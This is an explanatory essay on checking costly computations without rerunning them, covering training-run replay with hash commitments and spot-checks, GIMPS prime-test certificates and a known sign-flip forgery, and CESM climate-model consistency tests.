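# Checking expensive computations without fully rerunning them

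## What it means to check a computation without repeating it

Verifying a computation means establishing that a claimed output follows from a given program and input. The obvious method is to run the program again and compare the results, which takes little computing power for everyday programs. But some results come from training runs or simulations that occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and very few of the people who rely on them could afford a second run. The prover is the party that ran the computation and must convince others of the result. When the computation is the training of a machine-learning model, the prover is the trainer. The verifier checks the prover's claim, usually with far less computing power.

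The Chinese company DeepSeek made a claim of this kind about its language model V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, that comes to $5.576 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of comparable or lower performance, took 30.84 million GPU hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion, which Kahn (2025) attributed to DeepSeek's models and their low training cost. On the same day Fortune (2025) reported that several experts thought the company's claims were misleading or untrue.

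Repeating the run to settle the matter would have taken a cluster of 2,048 such chips nearly two months. Checking the arithmetic takes far less work. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 14.8 trillion tokens, which multiply to the 2.664 million hours it lists for the main stage of training. The general scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict a similar figure, about 2.5 million hours. This agreement makes the reported figure plausible, but it is weak evidence that the run took place as described, because someone could have calculated a matching figure from the same formulas without doing the run.

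### Three questions about one run

The dispute over DeepSeek mixed up three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Did the prover run the stated program on the stated input?
2. Did the prover report the run fairly?
3. Does the result support the conclusion that people draw from it?

For V3, the first question is whether DeepSeek trained this model, by this method, on 14.8 trillion tokens, in the stated number of hours. The second is whether the account omits something that would change a reader's view of it. DeepSeek states in its report that the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, trial runs that remove or alter one component to measure its effect. A reader who takes $5.576 million as the cost of developing the model therefore misreads a figure that may be accurate. Fortune gave a figure of under $6 million for R1, a newer DeepSeek model. On the third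 question, investors seem to have concluded that the industry would need fewer expensive chips. Even a flawless certificate for the V3 run would not show whether they were right, because that depends on what other developers do once training gets cheaper.

Methods that check execution answer only the first question. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of the German federal office for information security, set out an early scheme for checking training runs. He stresses that it shows which data went into the training, but not whether someone had planted malicious examples among them beforehand. Similarly, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a run followed a plan that the scientist posted in advance, but doesn't examine how the scientist arrived at the plan. A trainer who privately tried two hundred settings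 and posted the one that happened to do best would pass without falsifying anything.

### A long computation as a chain of states

What makes partial checking possible at all is that long computations proceed in small steps, each of which depends only on the state that the previous step left behind. Training is a good example. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which may number in the billions. In one training step the program takes a batch of examples and measures the network's error on it. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers giving how the error would change with a small change to each weight, and updates the weights so as to reduce the error. Then it takes the next batch. Berghoff writes the whole run as a chain

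f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → … → fₖ

in which every arrow applies the same training function to the current network and the next batch. Whoever knows the first network, the function and the order of the batches can work out the last network.

The weights alone are often too little to continue from. Many optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, keep running averages of earlier gradients, so two runs with identical weights and different averages will part ways at the next step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accordingly write a step as

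(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's state and d for the batch. If the program uses random numbers, the state of the random number generator belongs in the record too. A climate simulation has the same shape, with temperatures, winds and pressures on a grid in place of weights and a few minutes of simulated weather in place of a batch.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of this full state at one moment, and a segment is the computation between two consecutive checkpoints. To replay a segment, the verifier loads its starting checkpoint, runs the same steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. Floating-point arithmetic can make the two differ slightly even when the training was reported honestly, so the verifier usually accepts differences up to some tolerance. The verifier works from the training transcript,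 which contains the checkpoints, data order, code, settings and random seeds.

A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 1,000 segments, and replaying one segment takes a thousandth of the run's computation. The verifier can replay segment 700 without computing the 699 before it, because the checkpoint supplies the starting point. For a model with a billion weights and an optimizer that keeps two averages per weight, one checkpoint in 32-bit numbers takes up 12 gigabytes, and a thousand take up 12 terabytes. Fewer checkpoints would save storage but make each replay longer.

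Correct segments make a correct run only if they connect. The first must begin at the declared starting state, each later one must begin where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the model the trainer hands over. In Berghoff's design, each checkpoint appears once in the record, as both the end of one segment and the start of the next, so consecutive segments always connect. Nguyen and colleagues record the two ends of each segment separately. They acknowledge that, in the protocol as they describe it, a scientist could supply segments from one run and the finished model from another, and that a full implementation would have to compare the end of each segment with the start of the next.

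### Fixing the record before asking about it

A verifier who intends to replay only some segments needs assurance that the prover will not change the record after learning which ones. Cryptographic hash functions can provide this with little computation. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same data always give the same value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share a value. If the prover publishes the hash of a checkpoint, called a commitment, and produces the checkpoint later, the verifier can hash it and compare the two values to see whether the checkpoint has changed.

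A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets the prover commit to an entire record and later show that one checkpoint belongs to it without sending the rest. With a single hash over the whole record, the verifier would need the whole record to check it. To build a tree over eight checkpoints, the prover hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until the eight values are reduced to four, then two, then a single root. The prover publishes only the root. To show later that checkpoint 3 belongs to the record, the prover sends it with three hashes: the hash of checkpoint 4, the hash covering checkpoints 1 and 2, and the hash covering checkpoints 5 to 8. The verifier hashes checkpoint 3, combines the result with these hashes step by step, and compares the final value with the root. The number of hashes sent grows with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints, so proving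 that one checkpoint belongs to a record of 10,000 takes 14 hashes, which total less than half a kilobyte.

Berghoff builds such a tree from the settings, the hashes of the training data, the order in which the trainer used the data, and the weights at every checkpoint, and has the trainer sign the root. This also protects privacy, because the trainer discloses data only for the segments the verifier picks, and the intermediate hashes do not reveal the rest.

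A commitment fixes the data but doesn't show that they are real, because an invented checkpoint can be hashed just as a real one can. All the evidence comes from the replays, and they count only if the trainer commits before the verifier chooses which segments to replay. If the trainer knew the choice in advance, it could compute those segments honestly and invent the others. Without a commitment, the trainer could wait for the request, take arbitrary numbers as the starting weights of each requested segment, compute a hundred steps correctly from there and hand over the weights at both ends. Each replay would match, although no training run had taken place.

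*Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, surveys more elaborate cryptographic protocols that follow the same order of moves. They write that these protocols depend on "the element of surprise". One way to get it is to have the prover commit to the full contents of a proof before the verifier generates any queries about it. When more than one verifier needs convincing, the choice of what to check can come from a public source of randomness that did not exist at the time of the commitment. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

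### How much a spot-check catches

A spot-check replays only some segments, which the verifier picks. Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false, in the sense that an honest replay would not arrive at the recorded end. A segment drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k independent draws, the probability that all of them land on correct segments is (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one false segment is what remains:

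1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In practice a verifier would not replay the same segment twice. This slightly raises the chance of detection, because each correct segment removed from the pool increases the share of false ones among those left. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues derive the exact probability of detection for a related problem, checking that a remote server still holds a file, and show that the simple formula never overstates it.

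With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of missing everything is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05, so 300 checks catch the fraud with a probability of 95%. With 460 checks the probability is 99%, which is the example Ateniese and colleagues use for a file of 10,000 blocks. The formula does not include the total number of segments, so for the same f, 300 checks are as likely to catch fraud in a run of ten million segments as in a run of ten thousand. This makes the method attractive for very long runs.

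The same 300 checks are less likely to catch rare falsehoods. If ten of 10,000 segments are false, the checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 3%, and the verifier would have to replay 9,500 segments, nearly a full rerun, to raise it to 95%. In an intermediate case that Berghoff works through, a verifier who replays 50 of 2,500 segments misses all five false ones about nine times in ten.

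How much this matters depends on the cheat's goal. A trainer who wants to save half the cost of a run must invent about half the segments, and ten checks will expose that with a probability of 99.9%. A trainer who wants to slip something into the model may need only one false segment, because its recorded end need not resemble what training from its start would have produced. That end could be the weights of a different model. Berghoff describes a subtler version, in which the record shows an ordinary number of steps for a segment that contained many more, all on poisoned data. He considers checking segments with unusually large weight changes more often, but notes that the attacker could evade this by spreading the change over several neighbouring segments. So f, which counts false segments, is a poor measure of the harm they do.

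Spot-checks can miss small losses in stored files, so Ateniese and colleagues have the owner add redundant blocks before upload, which can be used to repair such losses. Anyone who wants to do lasting damage must then corrupt many blocks, which spot-checks are likely to detect. A plain training transcript has no such redundancy, and one false segment affects everything after it. The cryptographic proofs in Walfish and Blumberg's survey get a comparable effect by re-encoding the record of a computation so that the verifier can detect an invalid record by inspecting a few random places of the encoded record. This re-encoding requires much more work from the prover.

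The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails its replay. If a replay catches a false segment only with probability q, because the tolerance is loose or the falsification is slight, the formula should use q × f in place of f. If q is 0.5, the 95% in the example above drops to 78%.

### The terms of comparison

A checking method can be judged partly by its completeness and its soundness error. Completeness means that the verifier accepts honest work, and the soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. A verifier can trivially achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything, or a soundness error of zero by rejecting everything, so a method needs to be judged on both. When reruns differ slightly, a tighter tolerance catches more cheats but also rejects more honest runs. Liu and Sharma state theorems about both properties for their system.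 An honest record always passes, and they bound the probability that a record passes if it has at least a given number of invalid steps.

A soundness figure is close to meaningless unless we know how many steps must be invalid for a claim to count as false. For the 300 checks on 10,000 segments, the soundness error is 5% if a claim counts as false only when at least 1% of the segments are wrong, and 97% if one wrong segment is enough.

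The definition can even omit the original run. Shafer's MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026) starts with a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and claims 80% accuracy on validation data. The buyer wants to know whether the model is close to the best available in its class. Completeness here means that an honest seller can, with high probability, get the buyer to accept a near-optimal model. Soundness means that no seller can get a bad model accepted except with small probability. Neither condition depends on how the seller obtained the model. Shafer also requires that "Verification must be cheaper than learning", but there is a theoretical limit on how few examples verification can use. If d measures the richness of the class (its VC dimension), the number of examples the buyer needs grows at least with the square root of d, while the number needed to learn from scratch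 grows with d itself. For some classes, a protocol comes close to that limit.

Two more quantities are the prover's overhead and the verifier's work. The prover uses extra computing time, memory and storage to keep a record that others can check. Walfish and Blumberg accept some of this overhead as necessary for assurance. They set a stricter requirement for the verifier's work. A protocol must either take the verifier less work than running the program, or cover computations that the verifier could not run at all, for example because they use data private to the prover.

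Finally, the familiar alternatives to proofs differ most in what the verifier has to trust. Walfish and Blumberg note that running the same program on several machines and comparing their answers works only if the machines fail independently, which is doubtful when they share hardware and software. Auditing a small sample assumes that any wrong results are fairly frequent, which is the weakness in the formula above. Using special hardware to certify what it ran requires trusting the hardware and its maker. Replay with commitments requires a sound hash function and draws that the prover cannot predict. The verifier also needs the code, the relevant data and machines similar enough to reproduce a segment, and everyone who does not replay anything must trust that verifier.

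## Volunteer computing and the search for Mersenne primes

A volunteer computing project splits a large calculation into work units and sends them to home computers whose owners donate spare processor time. The project must then decide which results to believe. Each volunteer is a prover and the project is the verifier, but the project knows almost nothing about its provers. A machine may overheat and corrupt a number, or its owner may send back invented results. The New York Times reported that volunteers had falsified results at SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

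Many such projects run on BOINC, a software platform from the University of California, Berkeley. Its developer, Anderson, lists the difficulties in *BOINC* (2019): the devices differ from one another, are unreliable, and come and go. *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) reports that about 50 projects have used the platform, on millions of computers.

### Checking results from strangers' computers

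*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) points out that for many tasks, checking an output takes as much work as computing it. The simplest remedy is to send every work unit to two volunteers and accept the result if their results match. If they differ, the project sends out a third copy. This at least doubles the computing needed for each result. The check also fails if one person controls both machines.

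BOINC lets a project duplicate less of the work done by machines with a good record. The server counts how many results in a row from one machine have agreed with a duplicate. Once the count is high enough, it duplicates that machine's work only occasionally. A project that duplicates one in ten of a trusted machine's units does 10% extra computing for them instead of 100%. The risk is that if the machine starts returning false results, nine on average will be accepted before a duplicate exposes one.

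Duplicates help only if honest machines agree. Processors, operating systems and compilers can round floating-point numbers differently, and in a long molecular simulation these tiny differences may grow until two honest results are very different. The project can accept results that match within a tolerance if it knows how large the differences between honest results get. Otherwise it can send both copies to machines of the same type, for example with the same operating system and processor family, and require identical results. This takes no extra computing, but a work unit may wait longer for a suitable second machine, and a flaw that all machines of that type share will produce two identical wrong answers.

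Planted tasks avoid duplication altogether. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed them for projects whose participants have a reason to claim credit for work they did not do. Suppose a project is looking for the one input that makes a hash function produce a particular output, and gives each volunteer a range of a billion inputs to try. Almost every range is empty, so a lazy volunteer could report "nothing found" without trying any and would nearly always be right. The project therefore picks ten inputs from the range, computes their outputs, and adds these to the list of outputs the volunteer must look for. The volunteer cannot tell these planted outputs, called ringers, from the real target. A volunteer who searches only half the range has about a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten.

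To make the ringers, the project evaluates the function ten times, while the volunteer evaluates it a billion times. The project also has to hide the number of ringers, because a volunteer who knew it could stop after finding them all. But ringers work only for searches made up of many small, independent trials. If the work unit is one long chain of steps, the project can plant a known answer only by computing a whole chain itself, and a correct answer on that chain is weak evidence that the volunteer computed the others correctly.

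### The probable-prime test

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which George Woltman founded in 1996, hands out chains of this sort. Its volunteers look for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form M = 2ᵖ − 1. Mathematicians know of 52. For each candidate exponent p, the software first looks for small divisors of M. A divisor proves that M is not prime, and anyone can check it with one division, as with 47, which divides 2²³ − 1. If the software finds no divisor, it runs a probable-prime test, which according to GIMPS takes about a month on an average home computer or a week on a graphics processor.

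The test starts with the number 3. The program squares it, keeps the remainder after division by M, and repeats these steps on the remainder until it has done p squarings. GpuOwl's *PRPLL*, the documentation of a program that GIMPS volunteers use, says that M is probably prime if the result is 9 and certainly not prime otherwise. This rule follows from Fermat's little theorem, by which 3 raised to the power M − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, if M is a prime other than 3. The p squarings raise 3 to the power 2ᵖ, which equals M + 1. This exponent is two more than M − 1, so the remainder for a prime M must be 3², or 9.

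For p = 7, M is 127 and the chain runs

3 → 9 → 81 → 84 → 71 → 88 → 124 → 9

so 127 passes. For p = 11, M is 2,047 and the eleventh squaring gives 929, so 2,047 is composite. It is in fact 23 × 89, but nothing about the number 929 points to either divisor. When a volunteer reports that a Mersenne number is composite, the evidence is a final remainder of this kind, with millions of digits, and one mistake anywhere in the chain makes it worthless.

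For most of its history, GIMPS checked its results by running every test twice. Until 2018 it used the Lucas-Lehmer test, which starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the number and subtracts 2. The server stored the last 64 bits of the final value and compared them with those from a second run. To guard against faults in the program, each run began by shifting the bits of the starting number by a random amount, so that the two runs used different data. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate at about 1.5% for runs in which the software reported no serious error, and at around 50% for runs in which it did.

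The double-check took as long as the first run and usually came about eight years later. On 8 September 2025, GIMPS announced that it had verified every candidate smaller than a prime found in December 2017. With a 1.5% error rate, the project could also miss a prime on the first run and not learn of it until the double-check.

### The Gerbicz error check

In August 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed a way for a computer to check its own chain of squarings with little extra computation. It relies on the rule (ab)² = a²b², which also holds for remainders. Multiplying several numbers together and squaring the product therefore gives the same result as squaring each number first and then multiplying.

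Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking* describes the procedure. The program records the current value after every 2,000 squarings, giving u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Squaring each value 2,000 times should give the next, so squaring the product u₀u₁u₂ 2,000 times should give u₁u₂u₃. The program keeps a running product of these values. From time to time, it squares the previous product 2,000 times, multiplies by u₀, and compares the result with the current product. If they differ, an error has occurred, and the program returns to the last value that passed.

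One such comparison covers the previous four million squarings. Updating the product takes one multiplication per 2,000 squarings, and the comparisons add about the same amount of work, so the total overhead is 0.1%. An error can still go undetected if it occurs in the last 2,000 squarings of the test, or if another error cancels it, which is very unlikely. GIMPS rates tests with this check as more than 99.999% reliable.

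The Lucas-Lehmer test cannot use the check because it subtracts 2 after every squaring, and (ab)² − 2 is not the product of a² − 2 and b² − 2. According to its release notes, the best check GIMPS had for the Lucas-Lehmer test catches hardware errors only half the time. This is why the project moved in 2018 to the probable-prime test, which takes just as long to run.

GIMPS still ran every test twice because the check happens on the volunteer's own machine, and the project had to trust the volunteer's report that it had passed. Sending the saved values to the server would not have solved this. For record-size numbers, they take up several gigabytes, as Li and Gallot (2022) note in *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*. A cheat could also invent values that satisfy the single equation being tested, for instance by choosing all but one freely and solving for the last. *On the Gerbicz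 error check* describes the remedy of raising each value to a small random power before multiplying. Someone who has to supply the values before learning the powers cannot choose values to fit the equation.

### Folding the chain in half

In 2018, the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak published a protocol that combines random powers with repeated halving, so that the volunteer has to send only a few values. He designed it for verifiable delay functions, which take a long time to compute but little time to check. The prover claims that x, squared T times, gives y. *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, which Pietrzak wrote with Hoffmann, Hubáček and other colleagues, describes one round as follows.

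1. The prover sends the midpoint z, the value after T/2 squarings. There are now two shorter claims: that x becomes z after T/2 squarings, and that z becomes y after another T/2.
2. The verifier picks a random number r.
3. Both sides compute a new start, x′ = xʳz, and a new end, y′ = zʳy.
4. The prover now claims that x′ becomes y′ after T/2 squarings, and the two sides repeat the procedure with this claim.

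The new claim combines both halves of the old one. If both halves are true, T/2 squarings turn x into z and another T/2 turn z into y, so T/2 squarings also turn xʳz into zʳy. After a few rounds, few enough squarings remain for the verifier to do them itself and check the claim.

The chain for 127 is small enough to follow by hand. The prover claims that squaring 3 four times gives 71, and sends the midpoint 81. If the verifier picks r = 2, the new start is 3² × 81, which leaves a remainder of 94, and the new end is 81² × 71, which leaves 122. The verifier squares 94 twice, gets 73 and then 122, and accepts. If the prover had claimed 72 with the same midpoint, the new end would have been 79 and the check would have failed.

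If y is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong, whatever midpoint z the prover sends. The prover has to choose z before seeing r, and for most kinds of error, very few values of r make the mistakes in the two halves cancel.

The prover and verifier do not have to be online at the same time. Instead of the verifier choosing r at random, the software computes r as a hash of the claim and the midpoint, a standard technique called the Fiat-Shamir heuristic. Changing the midpoint changes r, so the prover still cannot choose a midpoint to fit an r known in advance. The software then saves the midpoints in a single file as a certificate that anyone can check later.

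### The certificate for exponent 136,279,841

The largest prime GIMPS has found so far has the exponent 136,279,841, and testing it takes that many squarings. Each value in the chain has the same number of bits, or about 17 megabytes. When GIMPS introduced certificates, it said that checking one takes less than 0.5% of the work of repeating the test. Eight rounds of folding achieve this, because they leave 1/256 of the squarings, or 0.39%.

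If the volunteer's program does 223 extra squarings, the length of the chain is divisible by 256. Each fold then halves the chain, so eight folds reduce it from 136,280,064 squarings to 532,344. A machine that takes a month to run the full test can do the remaining squarings in under three hours.

The volunteer can find the midpoints from values that the program passed during the test, without computing the chain again. The midpoint of the second round, for example, is the value a quarter of the way along the original chain, raised to the power r, times the value three quarters of the way along. All the later midpoints are similar products. The program needs to save 256 values during the test, which take up 4.4 gigabytes of disk. If r has 64 bits, raising them to the required powers takes about 24,000 multiplications, or 0.02% of the test. The certificate holds eight midpoints and the final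 value, which total about 153 megabytes. GIMPS tells volunteers to expect uploads of several hundred megabytes per test.

A spot-check that replayed one of the chain's 256 segments between saved values would also take 532,344 squarings, but would have only one chance in 256 of finding a single mistake. After eight folds, the same number of squarings tests all 256 segments at once.

GIMPS released the software with certificates on 10 September 2020 and expected the certificates to nearly double its output in the long run. On 8 April 2021 it stopped handing out first-time Lucas-Lehmer tests. GIMPS said certificates had by then made tens of thousands of future double-checks unnecessary. The old tests still needed second runs, a backlog GIMPS described as several years of work.

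Li and Gallot extended the method to tests that mix squarings with multiplications by a fixed number, such as the test for generalized Fermat numbers. The verifier can work out from the exponent how these extra multiplications change the relation between one saved value and the next, so the folding still works. They report that the method doubled the speed of the search at PrimeGrid, another volunteer project.

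### A wrong sign can pass

The certificates catch hardware errors, but Hoffmann and colleagues show that a malicious volunteer can fake one, contrary to GIMPS's mathematics page, which describes them as proofs "that cannot be faked". Boneh, Bünz and Fisch describe the attack in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*. It uses a number that becomes 1 after very few multiplications by itself. The simplest example is −1, whose square is 1.

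In the example with 127, 3 becomes 71 after four squarings. A cheat instead claims −71, which is the remainder 56, and sends −81, or 46, as the midpoint. If r = 3, the new start is 99 and the new end is 103. The verifier squares 99 twice, gets 22 and then 103, and accepts the false claim. This works for every odd r, because the wrong signs in the new end cancel and the one in the new start disappears at the first squaring. If r is even, the new end still has the wrong sign, and the cheat can try again in the next round. Over eight rounds, a cheat fails only if every r is even, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

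A volunteer could use this to report a prime as composite, with a valid certificate, by sending −9 in place of 9. The server could check for −9, but that would not stop every false report, because other numbers have a similar property when M is prime. Li and Gallot's security proof has the same weakness. It assumes that nobody can find a number with a small power equal to 1, but (−1)² = 1 for every modulus in these tests.

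According to Hoffmann and colleagues, both GIMPS and PrimeGrid knew about the problem and use the certificates more or less as checksums against honest errors. This seems reasonable for a search in which faulty hardware is the main worry and a saboteur would gain little, although a successful fake could delay the discovery of a prime by years. Such checks would not be good enough where the prover has money at stake.

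The same paper gives a repair for Proth numbers, which have the form k·2ⁿ + 1. The verifier first checks whether the claimed result differs from the result a prime would give by a factor that could be used to exploit the weakness. If it does, the verifier requires a proof about an earlier point in the chain. For the largest known Proth prime, whose test takes about 31 million multiplications, the verifier needs 10,046 multiplications and the prover needs 13,188 on top of the test itself. The repair accounts for 4,046 of the verifier's multiplications and 2,021 of the prover's. It protects only against passing off a prime as composite, the error that matters most in a prime search, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not extend it to Mersenne numbers.

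### Confirming the record prime

GIMPS still repeats the whole computation when a test comes out positive. On 11 October 2024, a test on a graphics processor in Dublin found that 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, a number of 41,024,320 digits, was probably prime. The processor was one of thousands that Luke Durant, a former Nvidia employee, had rented in data centres across 17 countries. The next day, a Lucas-Lehmer test on another of them, in San Antonio, Texas, also found the number to be prime. Volunteers then ran further Lucas-Lehmer tests with four different programs on Intel processors and on AMD and Nvidia graphics processors, finishing on 19 October (GIMPS, 2024).

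A certificate could not have replaced these runs. It shows that the squarings in a probable-prime test are correct, but a composite number can, very rarely, pass the test even when they are. The Lucas-Lehmer test proves primality but has no certificate of this kind, so confirming its result means running it again. Using different programs on different hardware makes it unlikely that one bug affected every run. The reruns add very little to the project's total computation because new primes are rare; the previous one had come almost six years earlier. The certificates save work on the composite numbers, which make up nearly all of the candidates.

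### What training lacks

GIMPS can require exact agreement because every correct machine produces the same integer. Its programs use floating-point arithmetic to multiply large numbers quickly, but after every squaring they round each piece of the result to the nearest whole number. Rounding removes the floating-point error completely as long as the error stays below 0.5, and the software checks that it does not exceed 0.4. The correct values in a training run are not whole numbers, so this rounding cannot be used, and small differences between two machines carry over into the next step and can grow.

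The folding also depends on the rule that the square of a product is the product of the squares. This rule lets a verifier merge two stretches of the chain into one of half their combined length and be confident that an error in either will show up in the result. No such rule is known for training steps. Adding or multiplying the weights from two checkpoints and training the mixture for a hundred steps does not generally produce the same mixture of the two later checkpoints, because the gradient is a complicated function of the weights. Even the subtraction of 2 in the Lucas-Lehmer test breaks the method, and a training step differs much more from plain squaring. A verifier of training therefore has to replay segments one at a time or use general-purpose cryptographic proofs, which require far more work from the prover.

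## Climate models: testing a new machine with short runs

Climate simulations are as hard to compare exactly as training runs, for the same reason. Climate modellers face this problem whenever they move a model to a new computer. Some now use a statistical test that needs little computation to check whether the new machine's output looks like another sample of the same simulated climate.

The test comes from the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) leads its development. Two identical runs on the same machine with the same number of processors should give bit-for-bit identical output. A different machine or compiler may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and makes the output differ starting at the first step.

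These differences grow quickly because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) changed the starting temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees and compared the run with an unchanged one. By the tenth half-hour step, the global averages of nearly all variables agreed to only a few digits. The two runs later develop different weather, although their long-term statistics should be the same.

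A tolerance is therefore of little use. A 1997 test allowed differences as large as those a tiny temperature change would cause over the first few days, but newer versions of the atmosphere model exceed such limits within a few steps. NCAR instead usually simulated several centuries, typically 400 years, on the new machine. A senior climate scientist then compared the results with those from a trusted machine and decided whether to approve them. This check took a lot of computing time and was subjective, and even a compiler upgrade could make it necessary.

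### Measuring the model's own spread

Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this check with three one-year runs. They first ran the accepted version for one simulated year 151 times on a trusted machine, randomly changing the starting temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time. The runs in this collection, called an ensemble, differ only because chaos amplifies those small changes, so their spread shows how much two correct runs can differ.

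For each run, the test takes 120 output variables of the atmosphere model, such as cloud cover, and averages each over the globe and the year. It then rescales every average x to

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that variable across the ensemble. Checking the 120 values one by one would be misleading, because many of them rise and fall together. It could also miss odd combinations, such as heavy rain with no clouds, when each value is normal by itself. The test therefore combines them into scores of the form

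s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂₀z₁₂₀

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights w. The first set of weights captures as much of the variation between runs as possible. Each further set captures as much as possible of what remains, and its scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The test uses the first 50 sets, called components. The first two account for 38% of the variation, but an error may show up in a component that normally varies very little.

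To test a new machine, the user makes three one-year runs on it and computes their scores with the same weights. A score counts as an outlier if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The machine fails if at least three components have outlier scores in at least two of the three runs.

The rule has to be this lenient because outliers are common even in correct runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each is an outlier with probability r = 4.55%, so about nine correct runs in ten have at least one among their 50 scores. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the probability that one component is an outlier in at least two of three runs as

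p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.6%

The probability that this happens to three or more of 50 components is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.5% in their own simulations, close to this ideal figure.

The user simulates three years instead of 400. The ensemble requires another 151 simulated years, but NCAR runs it once for each accepted version and distributes the resulting statistics with the model.

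### Trying it on known changes

With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the test passes a correct port 99.5% of the time, which measures its completeness. No single figure describes its soundness, because the chance of missing a change depends on what the change is. Baker and colleagues therefore tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew.

Five harmless changes, such as a different compiler, all passed. The researchers then altered eleven settings that climate scientists expected to affect the climate. Ten of these changes failed, with 9 to 45 components out of range. The eleventh, which passed, reduced the smoothing of small-scale motion by a tenth. That setting mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain and has little effect on a global yearly average.

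Results for other machines were less clear. Of nine configurations that CESM officially supported, three failed. Three components out of range are enough to fail the test, and these configurations had four or five. Two of the failures were on Mira, at Argonne National Laboratory, and Blue Waters, at the University of Illinois. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on both machines, some attempts passed and others failed. Later work traced Mira's failures to fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Mira passed when the instruction was switched off.

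The test has also found bugs. An early version failed decisively on Mira and passed everywhere else, and investigators found an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the same order as Mira. A new version of the sea-ice model, which its developers said would not change the climate, failed on every supported platform and turned out to contain several errors that separate tests of the ice model had missed.

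A failed test does not show where the error is. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes a search for the cause that begins with the output variables most affected. When one compiler version failed with 38 components out of range, Baker and colleagues found it more productive to stop using that version than to look for the cause.

### Nine time steps

Milroy and colleagues shortened the runs from a year to nine time steps, or about five simulated hours. They found that after nine steps, most variables had spread out measurably but not too far, contrary to the common belief that the model's early behaviour varied too much for a useful comparison. The new test uses an ensemble of 350 runs and takes values at the ninth step instead of yearly averages.

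Each run takes about a seventieth of the processor time of a one-year run. Starting up and reading and writing files take most of the time in a run this short, which limits the saving. The three test runs together take about as much processor time as two weeks of simulation, and the whole ensemble takes about as much as five years.

The two tests agreed on most changes, including all the compiler changes and the ten settings that had failed before. To study the disagreements, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs for each change and applied the pass rule to all 4,060 possible groups of three. The table gives the share of groups that failed.

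| Change to the model | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for air motion | 2.5% | 100% |
| Less smoothing of small-scale motion | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surface north of 57°N reflects no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times larger | 30.7% | 0.1% |

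The short test reliably catches the smoothing change that Baker and colleagues had missed. It even catches the change to glacier ice, which affects only 0.36% of grid cells. But it also rejects a new random number generator and a new time-stepping method, neither of which should affect the long-term climate.

The short test misses the last two changes because their effects take longer than five hours to appear. The runs start on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sun, so changing how much sunlight the surface there reflects has no effect at first. The drainage change initially affects only deep soil. Milroy and colleagues designed both changes to escape the short test, after it had detected every change that scientists and software engineers suggested. They recommend running the short test first and the one-year test only if the short test fails. This is reasonable for compiler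 upgrades and new machines, but it leaves errors that take longer to appear undetected. Running both tests once would not reliably catch them either, because the one-year test misses the error in the far north more than half the time.

Both versions still average over the whole globe. *HECT* (2020), which proposes a test that keeps more of the data, argues that this averaging discards information and makes real changes to the climate easier to miss. Price-Broncucia and colleagues reply that this has not been a problem in practice for the atmosphere, where it seems very difficult to find a realistic change that affects no global average. They acknowledge that for the ocean, averaging erased the effects of some changes. The test for CESM's ocean model therefore compares results at each grid point.

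### Revisions and new uses in 2025 and 2026

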